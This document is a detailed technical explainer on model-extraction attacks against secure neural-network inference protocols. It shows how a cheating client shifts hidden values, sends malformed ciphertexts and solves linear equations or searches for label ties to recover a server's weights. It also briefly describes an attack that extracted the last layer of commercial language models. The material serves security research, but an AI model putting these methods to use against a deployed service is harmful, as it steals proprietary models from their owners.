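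### How large a shift can be

A shift must be large enough to outweigh x but small enough that the sum doesn't pass the middle of the modular range and change sign. In the toy network, sums from 51 to 100 count as negative.

With input (1, 4), a shift of 40 fails to bypass the second ReLU. The hidden value 13 becomes 53, which the circuit interprets as −48 and replaces with 0. After the client subtracts 40, the second layer receives −40 instead of 13. If the client uses this shift on both ReLUs, the score is −2 + 80 = 78, or −23, when it should be −28. The client can't tell from the result that one of its shifts has failed.

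Silencing can fail in the opposite direction. If a hidden value is already −20, subtracting 40 gives −60, which is 41 modulo 101. The circuit treats this as positive and passes it on.

| Shift before the ReLU | Purpose | Works for hidden values from |
|---|---|---|
| +40 | Bypass | −40 to 10 |
| −40 | Silence | −10 to 39 |
| +25 | Bypass | −25 to 25 |
| −25 | Silence | −25 to 24 |

A shift of 40 is therefore a poor general choice for this network. A shift of about a quarter of the modulus p is best when the client knows nothing about the sign of x, because it leaves equal room on both sides. The operations then work for every hidden value smaller than about p/4 in size, or roughly ±260,000 with Gazelle's 20-bit modulus.

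Hidden values in real networks seem to be small enough for this to work. Ghodsi and colleagues report that most ReLU inputs are very small compared with the prime p. They needed small inputs for an unrelated reason, which is that their faster ReLU gets the sign of an input x wrong with probability |x|/p. The client can also keep hidden values small by submitting a small input, such as an image of zeros, or by replacing the previous layer's values with small ones.

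Shifts made after a ReLU bypass that ReLU's sign test, but the next layer multiplies them by its weights. In the toy network, setting the first hidden value to 0 and the second to 40 gives a score of −80, which appears as 21. This is harmless at the last layer, because the client knows the arithmetic is modulo 101 and can convert 21 back to −80. If another ReLU followed, its circuit would treat −80 as positive, so the client should use smaller replacement values in the middle of a network.

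The client must also express its shifts in the protocol's units. If the protocol stores numbers with 8 binary digits after the point, it represents 1 as 256. Multiplying by a weight stored in the same way yields 16 digits after the point, so a shift of 1 becomes 65,536. If the protocol rescales its numbers between the two shifts of a bypass, the client must rescale the second shift to match. The architecture and the number formats that both parties must use are public, so the client can calculate the correct scale, and this requirement does not prevent the attack.

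### Whether shifts are all a client can do

The theory of *additive attacks*, which predates Delphi, gives a partial answer. *Circuits Resilient to Additive Attacks with Applications to Secure Computation* (Genkin, Ishai and colleagues, 2015) studies computations made up of additions and multiplications, represented as circuits whose wires carry elements of a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. In an additive attack, the attacker adds a fixed number to the value on each wire, choosing these numbers without seeing the values.

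The paper shows that in several simple protocols designed for semi-honest parties, a malicious party can achieve nothing beyond an additive attack. Specifically, it proves that a cheating party has no more power in the real protocol than in an ideal world where a trusted party accepts a list of additions together with the inputs, and makes those additions while it computes.

One of these protocols keeps additive shares of every value, as Delphi does between layers. The parties add shared values locally. To multiply them, they use an idealised helper that takes numbers a and b from one party and u from the other, and gives the second party au + b. The two-party case shows why cheating reduces to shifts. Suppose that the cheating party holds x₁ and y₁, and the honest party holds x₂ and y₂. The product of x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂ has four terms:

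xy = x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂.

Each party computes one term alone, and they use the helper for the two mixed terms. The cheating party may give the helper x₁ + δ instead of x₁, and y₁ + ε instead of y₁. The sum then becomes xy + δy₂ + εx₂, which equals

(x + δ)(y + ε) − (δy₁ + εx₁ + δε).

The cheating party knows every number in the last bracket and can correct for the bracket in its own share, which leaves the product of two shifted values. In Genkin and colleagues' general proof, the simulator works out which share the cheating party should have used at each gate. The shift is the difference between that share and the one the party did use.

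This theorem does not apply directly to Delphi because it covers additions and multiplications with a perfect helper, while Delphi compares numbers inside garbled circuits and relies on encryption whose security depends on its implementation. But the same analysis works if each of Delphi's building blocks behaves perfectly and the client enters only numbers from 0 to p − 1. The vector that the client encrypts for the first layer and its first online message together determine an effective input. If the client enters a different number into a circuit than expected, the difference is a shift before or after a ReLU. The client can't alter the output labels without the server noticing, and its only other choice is to stop early.

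A Delphi client can alter the inputs and outputs of a ReLU but not the wires inside the garbled circuit, so in this respect it has less power than an attacker in the theory. Many protocols first compute a shared bit that records whether x is positive and then multiply x by this bit. Jagielski and colleagues show that a malicious party with access to this intermediate bit can flip it, which turns the ReLU into a function that keeps negative values and discards positive ones. They credit the Muse paper with the technique of adding large shifts before the ReLU, and combine it with bit flipping to obtain further outputs.

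#### Cheating that is not a shift

Both conditions in this argument matter. The first problem is numbers outside the proper range. Seven wires can carry any number up to 127, although no honest client of the toy network would enter more than 100. In Ghodsi and colleagues' description, the circuit adds the two shares and subtracts p at most once. If the client entered 120 and the server's share were 90, the circuit would get 210 − 101 = 109, treat it as negative and output 0. Full reduction modulo 101 would have given 8. Whether this error occurs depends on the server's random share, so entering an out-of-range number is a less reliable way for the client to disturb the value than the precise shift it could already make.

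A change to the circuit's design can give a cheating client more control. To save work, Ghodsi and colleagues let the garbled circuit compute only the sign of x, as 1 or 0, and multiply it by x afterwards using shares. The client supplies both −r and 1 − r, where r is its mask for the sign. The circuit outputs the first if x is negative and the second otherwise. If a cheating client entered 1 − r twice, the shared sign would always be 1, and the ReLU would pass every x unchanged, without a large shift or the p/4 limit. Entering −r twice would make every output 0. With other pairs of numbers, the client could multiply positive and negative values by two different factors of its choice. The design is meant only for semi-honest parties, but it shows that a cheating client's power depends on which inputs it supplies to the circuit.

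How a cheating party can change hidden values also depends on the form of the shares. *Efficient Multi-Party Computation*, by Genkin, Ishai and Polychroniadou, considers *packed* secret sharing, in which one share covers several hidden values. There, a cheating party can add a combination of the hidden values to one of them, such as a multiple of another. A Delphi client can't do this because Delphi shares each value separately.

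### Malformed ciphertexts

The other condition was that the encryption works perfectly. In preprocessing, the client sends the server what should be an encryption of a mask. A cheating client could instead send a ciphertext that no honest encryption would produce, hoping that the server's reply reveals more than W₁r − s. This attack doesn't use shifts, and if it worked, the client could learn weights before submitting an input or seeing a score.

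The danger comes from the noise in lattice-based encryption, the kind that Gazelle uses. In simplified form, when the client applies its secret key to a ciphertext for the number m, it gets (q/p)·m + e. Here q is a much larger modulus that the ciphertexts use, and e is the noise. The client rounds the noise away to find m. Suppose that the server multiplies the ciphertext by a weight w and subtracts its mask s. The client's key then gives

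(q/p)·(wm − s) + we.

The mask hides the weight times the message, w·m, but not the weight times the ciphertext's noise, w·e. A client that made the ciphertext knows e, so it can divide w·e by e to get w. Real ciphertexts pack thousands of numbers together and their noise mixes many weights, but the noise can still contain information about those weights.

One remedy is *noise flooding*, in which the server adds random noise much larger than w·e. The amount it needs depends on how large e can be, and a malicious client chooses e. Suppose that weights go up to 100, honest noise goes up to 20, and the server adds random noise of up to 2 million. This is a thousand times the largest honest w·e, so it hides w fairly well. But if the client makes a ciphertext with e equal to 1 billion, w·e is a multiple of 1 billion, and the server's noise is too small to hide w.

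The client's trick works only if the total noise stays below q/(2p), because larger noise would corrupt the message. Juvekar and colleagues use a q of about 60 bits and a p of about 20 bits, which puts the limit near 550 billion. Fresh noise in their scheme has a standard deviation of only 4. With parameters like these, a client could add much more noise than usual and still stay below the limit.

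The trick may not work against Gazelle, which doesn't use noise flooding. Juvekar and colleagues rejected noise flooding because it would have required much larger encryption parameters, and designed an interactive decryption protocol instead. But they too assume that the client follows the instructions, so their argument doesn't cover malformed ciphertexts. Whether the trick works against a particular system depends on how that system hides the server's computation and whether it checks what the client sends.

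The two published attacks on the weights need only shifts, not malformed ciphertexts. A defence against shifts may still fail to stop an attack that uses malformed ciphertexts, because a client can send one and then use all its shares correctly. To prevent this, the server could require a zero-knowledge proof that each ciphertext is well formed, or hide its computation in a way that holds for every ciphertext a client could send.

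## Recovering weights from the output scores

A client that can shift hidden values can recover a network's weights by solving linear equations. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra, Srinivasan and Popa, 2021) presents this attack and a protocol that prevents it. The attack runs from the last layer back to the first, as Hashemi, Mehta and colleagues explain in *FaultyGarble*, a paper on a related attack that uses lasers. The client starts with the last layer because it can read that layer's outputs, which are the scores. Once it knows the last layer's weights, it can use the scores to work out the previous layer's outputs.

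### The last layer

Suppose the last layer has m inputs and n scores, so its weight matrix W has n rows and m columns. The client sets every hidden value that feeds this layer to zero. The scores then equal the bias b.

In the next query, the client silences the same hidden values but adds 1 to the first of them after the ReLU. The layer now receives the unit vector e₁ = (1, 0, …, 0), and the scores are

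We₁ + b,

which is the first column of W plus the bias. The client subtracts b and has n of the weights. It does the same for each of the other inputs, so the whole layer takes m + 1 queries. The input that the client submits to the network has no effect on these scores, so it can submit anything.

### The hidden layers

A *neuron* is one hidden value together with the weights and bias that produce it. Suppose a hidden layer has m inputs and h neurons, and the client already knows every later layer. The client feeds this layer a unit vector as before. (For the first layer it needs no shifts, because it can submit the unit vector as its input.) Before the ReLU, the layer's output is a vector v with h entries, equal to one column of the weight matrix plus the layer's bias.

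An ordinary ReLU would erase the negative entries of v. The client therefore bypasses this ReLU and all the later ones, which makes the rest of the network linear:

scores = Av + c.

Here A is the product of the later weight matrices, and c is the combined contribution of the later biases. The client can calculate both.

A layer usually has many more neurons than the network has scores. With 128 neurons and 10 scores, a query gives 10 equations for the 128 unknown entries of v, and repeating the query only gives the same 10 equations again. The client gets new equations by reading the neurons in groups of n. It bypasses the ReLU for the neurons in one group and silences all the others in that layer, so that

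scores = Gu + c,

where u holds the group's n entries of v and G holds the n matching columns of A. Now there are as many equations as unknowns, and the client can solve for u. With 128 neurons and 10 scores, it needs 13 groups, the last of which has only 8 neurons.

After reading all the groups for one unit vector, the client moves on to the next. It also reads all the groups once with zeros as the layer's input to get the biases.

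### Recovering the toy network

The toy network has the first-layer rows (2, −1) and (1, 3), the second layer w₂ = (1, −2), and no biases. It has only one score, so the client must read its two hidden neurons one at a time. Six queries are enough:

| Query | Input | First hidden value | Second hidden value | Score | Weight recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | Replace with 1 | Silence | 1 | First entry of w₂: 1 |
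| 2 | (0, 0) | Silence | Replace with 1 | 99, or −2 | Second entry of w₂: −2 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | Bypass | Silence | 2 | First row of W₁, first entry: 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | Silence | Bypass | 99, or −2 | Second row of W₁, first entry: −2 ÷ −2 = 1 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | Bypass | Silence | 100, or −1 | First row of W₁, second entry: −1 ÷ 1 = −1 |
| 6 | (0, 1) | Silence | Bypass | 95, or −6 | Second row of W₁, second entry: −6 ÷ −2 = 3 |

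Query 5 recovers a negative weight, which the ReLU would normally hide. This example reuses the masks from the earlier runs, although a real query would use new ones. The hidden values for the input (0, 1) are −1 and 3.

With shifts of 25, the first circuit computes −1 + 25 = 24 and subtracts the altered mask, 60 + 25 = 85, so the server decodes 40. The second circuit computes 3 − 25 = −22, replaces it with 0 and subtracts 90, so the server decodes 11. The server computes 40 − 22 + 20 = 38, and the client adds its 62 to get 100, which represents −1.

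A second score would let the client read both neurons at once. Suppose the network also had a score with the weights (3, 1). If the client submits (1, 0) and bypasses both ReLUs, the scores are 0 and 7. It solves

u₁ − 2u₂ = 0 and 3u₁ + u₂ = 7,

and finds u = (2, 1), the first column of W₁. The first layer would then take two queries instead of four. The last layer would still take two, so four queries would recover eight weights.

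### Counting the queries

The count follows from the procedure. A layer with m inputs needs m unit vectors and one run with zeros, and the client repeats each of these for every group of neurons. The total for the layer is

(m + 1) · ⌈h/n⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The layer has (m + 1)·h weights and biases, so each query recovers about n of them, or 1/n of a query per parameter. The formula also covers the last layer, where h equals n and there is one group. In their comparison of extraction attacks, Chen and Fan give the same rate for the Muse attack, one query per parameter divided by the number of classes.

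A network with 784 inputs (one per pixel of a 28-by-28 image), 128 hidden neurons and 10 scores has 101,770 parameters. Recovering them takes 129 queries for the last layer and 785 · 13 = 10,205 for the first, or 10,334 in total. Depth affects the number of queries only because a deeper network usually has more parameters.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues attacked networks without biases, as Hashemi and colleagues note. This simplifies the attack because every hidden value is zero when the client submits zeros. The client can add 1 to any hidden value without first setting the others to zero, and it needs no run to measure the biases, so a layer takes m · ⌈h/n⌉ queries.

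A client could sometimes use fewer queries, because one score can encode several small weights. If the second layer of the toy network receives (1, 10), the score is 1 − 20 = −19. A client that knows all the weights lie between −4 and 5 can recover both, since only 1 and −2 satisfy −19 = 1 + 10 · (−2). A larger modulus allows each score to encode more weights. The formula therefore describes a simple attack, not the minimum number of queries a client needs.

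### When the equations have one solution

The client can solve for a group only if the square matrix G is invertible modulo p, meaning its determinant is not a multiple of p. In the example with two scores, the determinant is 1·1 − (−2)·3 = 7. If the second score had the weights (2, −4) instead of (3, 1), it would always be twice the first, and the client would learn only u₁ − 2u₂.

The client can easily foresee such failures because it knows G before it sends the query. It can then try a different or smaller group of neurons. A narrow later layer can force it to use smaller groups throughout. If a layer of 4 neurons lies between the target layer and the 10 scores, everything that reaches the scores passes through 4 numbers, and the client can read only 4 neurons at a time.

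The client can also change A by silencing neurons in later layers. Suppose an earlier neuron feeds two later neurons with weight 1 each, and the later neurons feed the only score with weights 2 and −2. When the client bypasses both later ReLUs, the two contributions cancel and the score does not depend on the earlier neuron. If the client silences one of the two later neurons, the earlier neuron's value reaches the score multiplied by 2 or −2.

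If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, the client can't recover the neuron's incoming weights with any choice of shifts, because the neuron's value never affects a score. The incoming weights therefore don't affect any prediction, and a copy of the model doesn't need them.

The condition would be different if the client could see a layer's inputs and outputs but not choose the inputs. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) studies this case, which could arise if one later protocol reused its garbled circuits. The client collects many pairs of inputs and outputs and fits the weights by linear regression. This has a unique solution only if the inputs vary in enough directions. Otherwise, the client can add a small penalty on large weights (ridge regression) and accept an approximate answer. In a test on one fully connected layer, the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001. The client in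 the Muse attack supplies unit vectors, so its inputs always vary enough, and only the later layers can prevent a unique solution.

### What exact recovery means

In the toy network, the recovered weights are exact because every step is exact arithmetic modulo 101. A real protocol scales each weight and rounds it to a whole number, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*. With 8 binary digits after the point, a weight of 0.3 is multiplied by 256 to give 76.8, which rounds to 77. The client can recover the 77, but it can't tell whether the owner's original weight was 0.3 or 0.301, because the protocol never uses the original. The copy still gives the same predictions as the service.

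Deep networks make exact recovery harder. Each layer adds 8 more binary digits after the point, and after two layers the resulting 24 digits no longer fit a 20-bit modulus. A protocol for a deep network must therefore rescale its numbers during the computation, which drops digits. Li and colleagues also point out that secure protocols for rescaling introduce small random errors. The client's equations then hold only approximately.

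The client can still obtain exact weights by rounding, as long as the total error is less than half a unit. If it calculates 76.8 for a stored weight, the weight must be 77. The client can also give a layer an input of 16 instead of 1 and divide the result by 16. This reduces errors that arise after that layer by a factor of 16, as long as the hidden values still fit the range for a bypass. If the client rounds every weight in a layer correctly, no error carries over into its calculations for the previous layer.

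Even an invertible G can turn small errors in the scores into large errors in the answer. Suppose the two rows of G are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). The client finds u₂ by subtracting the first score from the second and dividing by 0.01, so an error of 0.01 in a score becomes an error of 1 in u₂. The client should choose groups that avoid nearly identical rows, or read the neurons one at a time.

The attack by Li and colleagues indicates roughly how accurately a client can recover weights when it does not control the hidden values. It targets protocols that save time by showing the client each layer's values in shuffled order. The client also solves a linear system in this attack, and the weights it recovered for two small language models differed from the true ones by between 0.0001 and 0.01.

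### Convolutions

The same equations apply to a convolution, but it has far fewer unknowns than its matrix has entries. For example, a layer might use 3-by-3 filters to turn 64 input channels into 64 output channels, on images of 32 by 32 pixels. (A channel is one of the image-like grids of numbers in a layer's input or output.) The layer's matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or more than 4 billion entries, but only 36,864 distinct weights, because the same filters apply at every position.

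To read the filters, the client sets one pixel of one input channel to 1 and everything else to 0. Around that pixel, each output channel then contains the 9 weights that connect it to the chosen input channel, with the output channel's bias added to each. Each query returns 10 scores, so the client reads these 9 · 64 = 576 unknown values in 58 groups, silencing all other positions each time. It needs 64 · 58 = 3,712 queries for the weights of all the input channels and 7 more for the biases, which is again about one tenth of a query per parameter.

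Some choices of group make G non-invertible. Many image classifiers average each channel over all positions just before the last layer, so two positions in the same channel affect every score equally and give G two identical columns. The same happens in earlier convolutions if the client bypasses all the later ReLUs, because moving a value to a neighbouring position only moves its effects, which does not change the average (except near the image's edge). The client can avoid this by taking each group's members from different channels. In the example, it would read 10 channels at a time for each of the 9 filter positions, which takes 63 groups instead of 58.

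Some networks use max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window. Chen and Fan's attack handles this by adding a large negative shift to the unwanted values. A client in the Muse attack can do the same, so that the value it wants to read is always the largest in its window.

### What the experiments found

Lehmkuhl and colleagues compared their attack with the best black-box attack of the time, from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020). That attack recovers a small network up to floating-point precision by searching for inputs at which a ReLU switches on or off. Hashemi and colleagues give query counts for both attacks on four networks. Each network is named by its layer widths, from the inputs to the single score. The last column divides the black-box count by the Muse count.

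| Network | Weights | Queries, Muse attack | Queries, black-box attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 (about 3.0 million) | 30 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 (about 600,000) | 24 |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | 620 | 2^17.1 (about 140,000) | 227 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 210 | 2^16 (about 66,000) | 312 |

In every row, the Muse attack uses exactly one query per weight, as the formula predicts for a network with one score and no biases. The ratios run from 24 to 312, as in the talk slides by Lehmkuhl and colleagues. Their paper's abstract gives 22 to 312, but the difference is too small to matter.

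The attack is at its slowest on these four networks because each outputs only one score. With 10 scores, the client would need only about a tenth of a query per parameter. The ratios also depend heavily on the network. The advantage is greatest for the two networks with two hidden layers, although these are by far the smallest, and least for the two wide networks with a single hidden layer.

According to the slides, the attack recovers the weights perfectly and works on networks with 100 times the depth and 60 times the parameters of those in the black-box work. If the comparison is with the largest network in the table, that would be about 6 million parameters. The depth claim is harder to reconcile with Chen and Fan, who list a maximum of 4 layers for the black-box attack and 10 for the Muse attack, a factor of only 2.5. The method has no fixed depth limit, but rescaling errors build up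 as the network gets deeper. The evidence for exact recovery is therefore stronger for shallow networks than for very deep ones.

The experiments probably simulated the protocol. The public code from Lehmkuhl and colleagues contains the attack as Python scripts, separate from the Rust programs that carry out the cryptography. Their instructions for repeating the paper's experiments explain how to measure the protocol's speed and communication but not how to run the attack against a server. A script can add the shifts directly to the hidden values of an ordinary network, without encryption or garbled circuits.

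A simulation is a fair test of the equations, because changing a share by some amount changes the hidden value by exactly that amount. If the script uses ordinary fractions instead of the protocol's modular arithmetic, it can miss practical difficulties, such as hidden values that leave the range in which a bypass works, or digits lost in rescaling. Neither difficulty would protect a shallow network for long, since the client can choose small inputs and repeat a query that gives an implausible result.

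### Does the client see the scores?

The attack needs numerical scores, and standard protocols give them to the client in the last step. Xu and colleagues, for example, define the client's output as the result of the last linear layer. The prediction-changing attack by Xue and colleagues depends on the same property. They find it in several kinds of private inference, including every current protocol they list that uses only homomorphic encryption.

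An owner who wants to reveal less has to change the protocol. The server holds only one share of each score, so it can't round the scores or pick out the highest without further cryptography. The two parties would need another garbled circuit, or something similar, that takes both shares and returns the reduced answer. Unless this circuit checks the client's shares, the client can supply altered ones and shift the scores before the circuit processes them.

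#### Rounded scores

Suppose a circuit rounds the toy network's score to the nearest multiple of 10. The score of −2 in query 2 becomes 0, so the client can't read the weight directly from it. If the client replaces the second hidden value with 20 instead of 1, the score is −40, which rounding leaves unchanged. The client then divides by 20 to get the weight, −2. In general, replacing a hidden value with T makes the rounding error in the weight T times smaller. The modulus limits how large T can be.

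The client can also keep the small input and shift the score. Adding 6 to the score of −2 gives 4, which the circuit rounds to 0, while adding 7 gives 5, which it rounds up to 10. From the change at 7, the client can infer that the score is 5 − 7 = −2. It can find this shift with four further queries by halving the range of possible shifts each time. If the circuit rounded to multiples of 1,024, it would need ten. The client can search for all n scores at the same time because it has a separate share of each. Rounding therefore makes the attack several times slower but does not prevent it.

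#### Noisy scores

The server can add noise without a circuit by adding a random number to its share of each score. Rounding its share has a similar effect, since the share is random for each query and the rounding error varies with it. The client can remove most of this noise by averaging over repeated queries. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, averaging 10,000 repetitions reduces it to 0.1, which is small enough to identify a whole-number weight. Replacing the hidden value with 100 instead of 1 has the same effect in a single query, if the modulus is large enough.

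Xue and colleagues recognise that averaging removes zero-mean noise, so their defence adds noise with a nonzero mean in the network's last two layers. They designed it to stop clients from manipulating predictions, and it would probably be less effective against weight recovery. If the noise's mean stays the same from query to query, the client can't distinguish it from part of the bias. The client subtracts the bias when it calculates the weights, so it would still recover the correct weights, and only its values for the biases would be wrong.

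#### Probabilities

Some services convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their scores, so the client can still calculate all the differences. Chen and Fan therefore treat a full list of probabilities as equivalent to the scores. The client can't detect whether the same number has been added to all the weights in a column of the last layer, but this doesn't affect the probabilities because it changes every score equally. In the hidden layers, the client can recover the weights themselves. It reads the neurons in groups of n − 1 because it has n − 1 differences instead of n scores.

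#### Only the highest scores

If a service returns only the k highest scores, a cheating client can still choose which scores it gets. It adds a large number to its shares of the k scores it wants, so that the circuit selects them, and subtracts the number afterwards.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used a similar method against commercial language models that did not run under a secure protocol. Some of these services let customers raise the scores of chosen words, so an attacker could bring different words to the top in turn and reconstruct the whole list of scores. For less than 20 dollars, the attack recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, up to changes that leave the outputs the same.

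If the client in private inference sees only the top k of the n scores, it can use groups of k neurons instead of n, so the attack takes about 1/k of a query per parameter. For the network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 scores, seeing only the top three would raise the total from 10,334 queries to 34,271. Even a single score per query is enough, as in the toy network. If the service returns only the name of the highest-scoring class, the client has no number to put into its equations and must look for the shifts at which the name changes.

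## Recovering weights from the predicted label alone

A service that returns only the name of the winning class, the *label*, gives an ordinary attacker very little information. A client that can shift hidden values can still recover nearly all the weights using SEEK (Safe-Error Extraction attack), which Chen and Fan describe. The client first chooses shifts that make two classes tie for the highest score, then makes further shifts inside the network and checks whether they break the tie. A label carries much less information than a list of scores, so SEEK takes many more queries than the score-based attack, but its errors don't build up with depth.

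In a label-only service, a final secure computation picks the class with the highest score from both parties' shares of the scores. As with rounded scores, the client can shift each score by altering its share of that score.

### Finding a tie

A *critical point* is a choice of input and shifts for which exactly two classes tie for the highest score. The client finds one by bisection, repeatedly halving the range in which the label changes.

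The toy network needs two classes for this. Class A has the last-layer weights (1, −2), as before, and class B has (3, 1). For the input (1, 4), the hidden values are −2 and 13, which the ReLUs turn into 0 and 13. Class A scores −26 and class B scores 13, so the label is B. If the client adds 64 to A's score, the label becomes A. The tie must lie somewhere between:

| Shift added to A's score | A's score | B's score | Label |
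|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 13 | B |
| 48 | 22 | 13 | A |
| 40 | 14 | 13 | A |
| 36 | 10 | 13 | B |
| 38 | 12 | 13 | B |
| 39 | 13 | 13 | Tie |

The client sees only the labels. At an exact tie, the label is whichever class the protocol's tie-breaking rule selects, so the client confirms the tie with two more queries, one adding 1 to A's score and the other adding 1 to B's. If the labels are A and B respectively, the scores were tied. If the scores had been 2 or more apart, both queries would have given the same label. The rest of the attack relies on this *tie test*.

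For larger networks, Chen and Fan start the search by drawing two random shift vectors of the same length for one layer, redrawing both until they give different labels. They then try the midpoint, rescaled to that length, and keep the half in which the label changes. If the midpoint gives a third class, that class replaces one of the original two. When they attack a hidden layer, they run this search on the outputs of the last ReLU layer.

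The toy search also showed that B's score was 39 higher than A's. A client could measure every score difference this way and put the results into the equations of the score-based attack. At about 20 halvings per difference, this would take roughly 20 queries per parameter. But the client would again have to work backwards from the last layer, and errors in its estimates for later layers would affect its estimates for earlier ones. SEEK avoids both problems.

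### The safe-error idea

SEEK borrows its main idea from attacks on hardware such as smart cards. *Fault Injection and Safe-Error Attack for Extraction of Embedded Neural Network Models* (Hector, Moëllic and colleagues, 2023) explains the idea with a device that encrypts messages under a secret key. The attacker uses a laser to force one bit of the key to 1 while the device is working. If the ciphertext is wrong, the bit was 0, and if it is correct, the bit was already 1. The attacker repeats this for every bit.

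Hiding the scores fails because the client only needs to know whether a shift had an effect. Fault attacks on cryptographic devices exploit a similar weakness. Designers had proposed that a device check its result before sending it, so that no faulty ciphertext would leave the device. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, pointed out that an attacker can still learn key bits from whether the device gives a correct answer.

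For layers far from the output, Chen and Fan use shifts that do not affect the rest of the network as long as the hidden value lies in a certain range. The client increases the shift until the tie breaks, and the size of the shift then gives the hidden value. They reject shifting the hidden value directly and recording how the ties move, because in these layers the relation between a shift and the label becomes too complicated to analyse.

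### Reading one hidden value

Suppose the client has found a tie and wants to know x, one of the values entering a ReLU. The client first subtracts 1 from x before the ReLU. If x is negative or zero, the ReLU still outputs 0 and the tie remains. If x is positive, the output falls and the tie normally breaks.

For a negative x, the client adds a shift η before the ReLU and increases it with each query. The ReLU outputs 0 until η exceeds −x, so the largest shift that preserves the tie is −x.

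For a positive x, the client subtracts η before the ReLU and adds η again afterwards. The next layer receives

ReLU(x − η) + η,

which equals x as long as η is no larger than x. Beyond that point the ReLU outputs 0, and the next layer receives η instead. The largest shift that leaves the tie intact is therefore x itself.

In the toy network, the client keeps the input (1, 4) and the shift of 39 that made the scores equal. The first hidden value is −2. When the client adds 2 to it, the ReLU still outputs 0 and both scores stay at 13. When the client adds 3, the ReLU outputs 1, which raises A's score to 14 and B's to 16. This breaks the tie, so the client concludes that the value was −2.

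The second hidden value is 13, so the client subtracts η before the ReLU and adds it back afterwards. Halving the range from 0 to 32 gives:

| η | Value entering the ReLU | Value reaching the last layer | A's score | B's score | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −3 | 16 | 7 | 16 | Broken |
| 8 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 13 | Intact |
| 12 | 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 | Intact |
| 14 | −1 | 14 | 11 | 14 | Broken |
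| 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 13 | Intact |

The client needs only the tie test, which takes at most two queries per row. It never sees the scores in this table and doesn't need to know the last layer's weights.

The method can miss a change that changes the scores of both tied classes equally. If the second hidden value had the same weight in A's score as in B's, changing it would not break the tie. Chen and Fan expect the test to detect a real change "with overwhelming probability". If the client suspects the test missed a change, it can search for a tie between two other classes.

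### From hidden values to weights

A client that can read the values entering a ReLU can recover the linear layer before it. As in the score-based attack, it feeds that layer zeros to get the biases, and then one non-zero input at a time to get the weights. If the j-th output is b_j with zeros and y_j with the non-zero input x_i, the weight that connects the two is

(y_j − b_j) / x_i.

In the toy network, the client can submit (0, 1) as its input, which makes the hidden values −1 and 3, the second column of W₁. The client reads the −1 directly, whereas the score-based attack had to bypass the ReLU to recover it. The client must find a new tie whenever it changes the layer's input, because the scores change too.

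A larger input again reduces the effect of measurement errors. For a layer with n input channels and k-by-k filters, Chen and Fan use an input of √(nk²/4). With 64 channels and 3-by-3 filters, the input is 12, so an error of 0.001 in a hidden value causes an error of less than 0.0001 in the weight.

#### Convolutions

The client can measure more accurately because a convolution applies the same filter at every position. When the layer receives only zeros, every position in an output channel holds the same bias. The client shifts all these positions together. Once the shift is too large, they all change at once, which affects the scores much more than a change at a single position would.

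To get the same advantage for the weights, the client sets a regular grid of pixels in one input channel to a known number. With 3-by-3 filters, it uses every third pixel in every third row. Wherever the filter lies, it then covers exactly one non-zero pixel, so each output position holds the bias plus a single weight times that number. On a 32-by-32 image, each of the 9 weights appears in at least 100 positions, and the client shifts all of these together. (This pattern assumes that the filter moves one pixel at a time.)

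#### Max-pooling

To read a value that enters a max-pooling step, the client subtracts a large number from all the other values, as in the score-based attack. The ReLU then outputs 0 for every window that doesn't contain the value. With these shifts in place, the client can find a tie and measure the value as before. If the windows overlap, the value can appear in several outputs, and the client must add η to all of them when it reads a positive value.

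#### Skip connections

ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, contain *skip connections*, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. In a typical block, the input passes through a convolution, a ReLU and a second convolution. The skip connection then adds the block's input to the result, and the sum passes through a final ReLU.

To recover the second convolution's weights, the client sets the block's input to zero so that nothing comes through the skip connection. It then sets the outputs of the middle ReLU to the values it wants to feed into the convolution. Some skip connections have their own convolution, which shrinks the image. To recover that convolution's weights, the client sets the middle ReLU's outputs to zero and sends its chosen values through the skip connection.

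In a block of this second type, the biases of the two convolutions are always added together before the final ReLU. No shift can separate them, but the client needs only their sum to copy the network.

#### The last layer

No ReLU follows the last linear layer, so the client can only compare the layer's outputs, not read them one by one. It feeds the layer zeros and searches for the score shifts that make two classes tie. If class B's score must be raised by 5 to tie with class A's, then B's bias is 5 lower than A's. With n classes, n − 1 such comparisons give all the biases up to a shared unknown constant. The client then sets one input at a time to a known value and compares that input's weights in the same way, which leaves one more unknown constant per input.

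In the toy network, an input of (1, 0) to the last layer gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 3, so the scores tie when the client adds 2 to A's. An input of (0, 1) gives scores of −2 and 1, and the client must add 3 to make them tie. The client learns that B's weights exceed A's by (2, 3), but it can't tell whether A's and B's weights are (1, −2) and (3, 1) or (0, 0) and (2, 3). The two pairs give the same label for every input, as long as the scores stay within the range of the modular arithmetic.

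The client can copy the service without the missing numbers, as in the score-based attack on probabilities. The copy can even give the probabilities that the owner withheld.

### The test on ResNet-18

Chen and Fan tested the attack on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, which they trained for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They needed 45.8 queries per parameter on average, or about 536 million for the whole network. The mean relative error was 4.35 × 10⁻⁵ for the weights and 6.68 × 10⁻⁶ for the biases. At the mean error for weights, the client would recover a weight of 0.3 to within about 0.000013. (Their abstract gives a much looser figure, an average error below 0.03%.)

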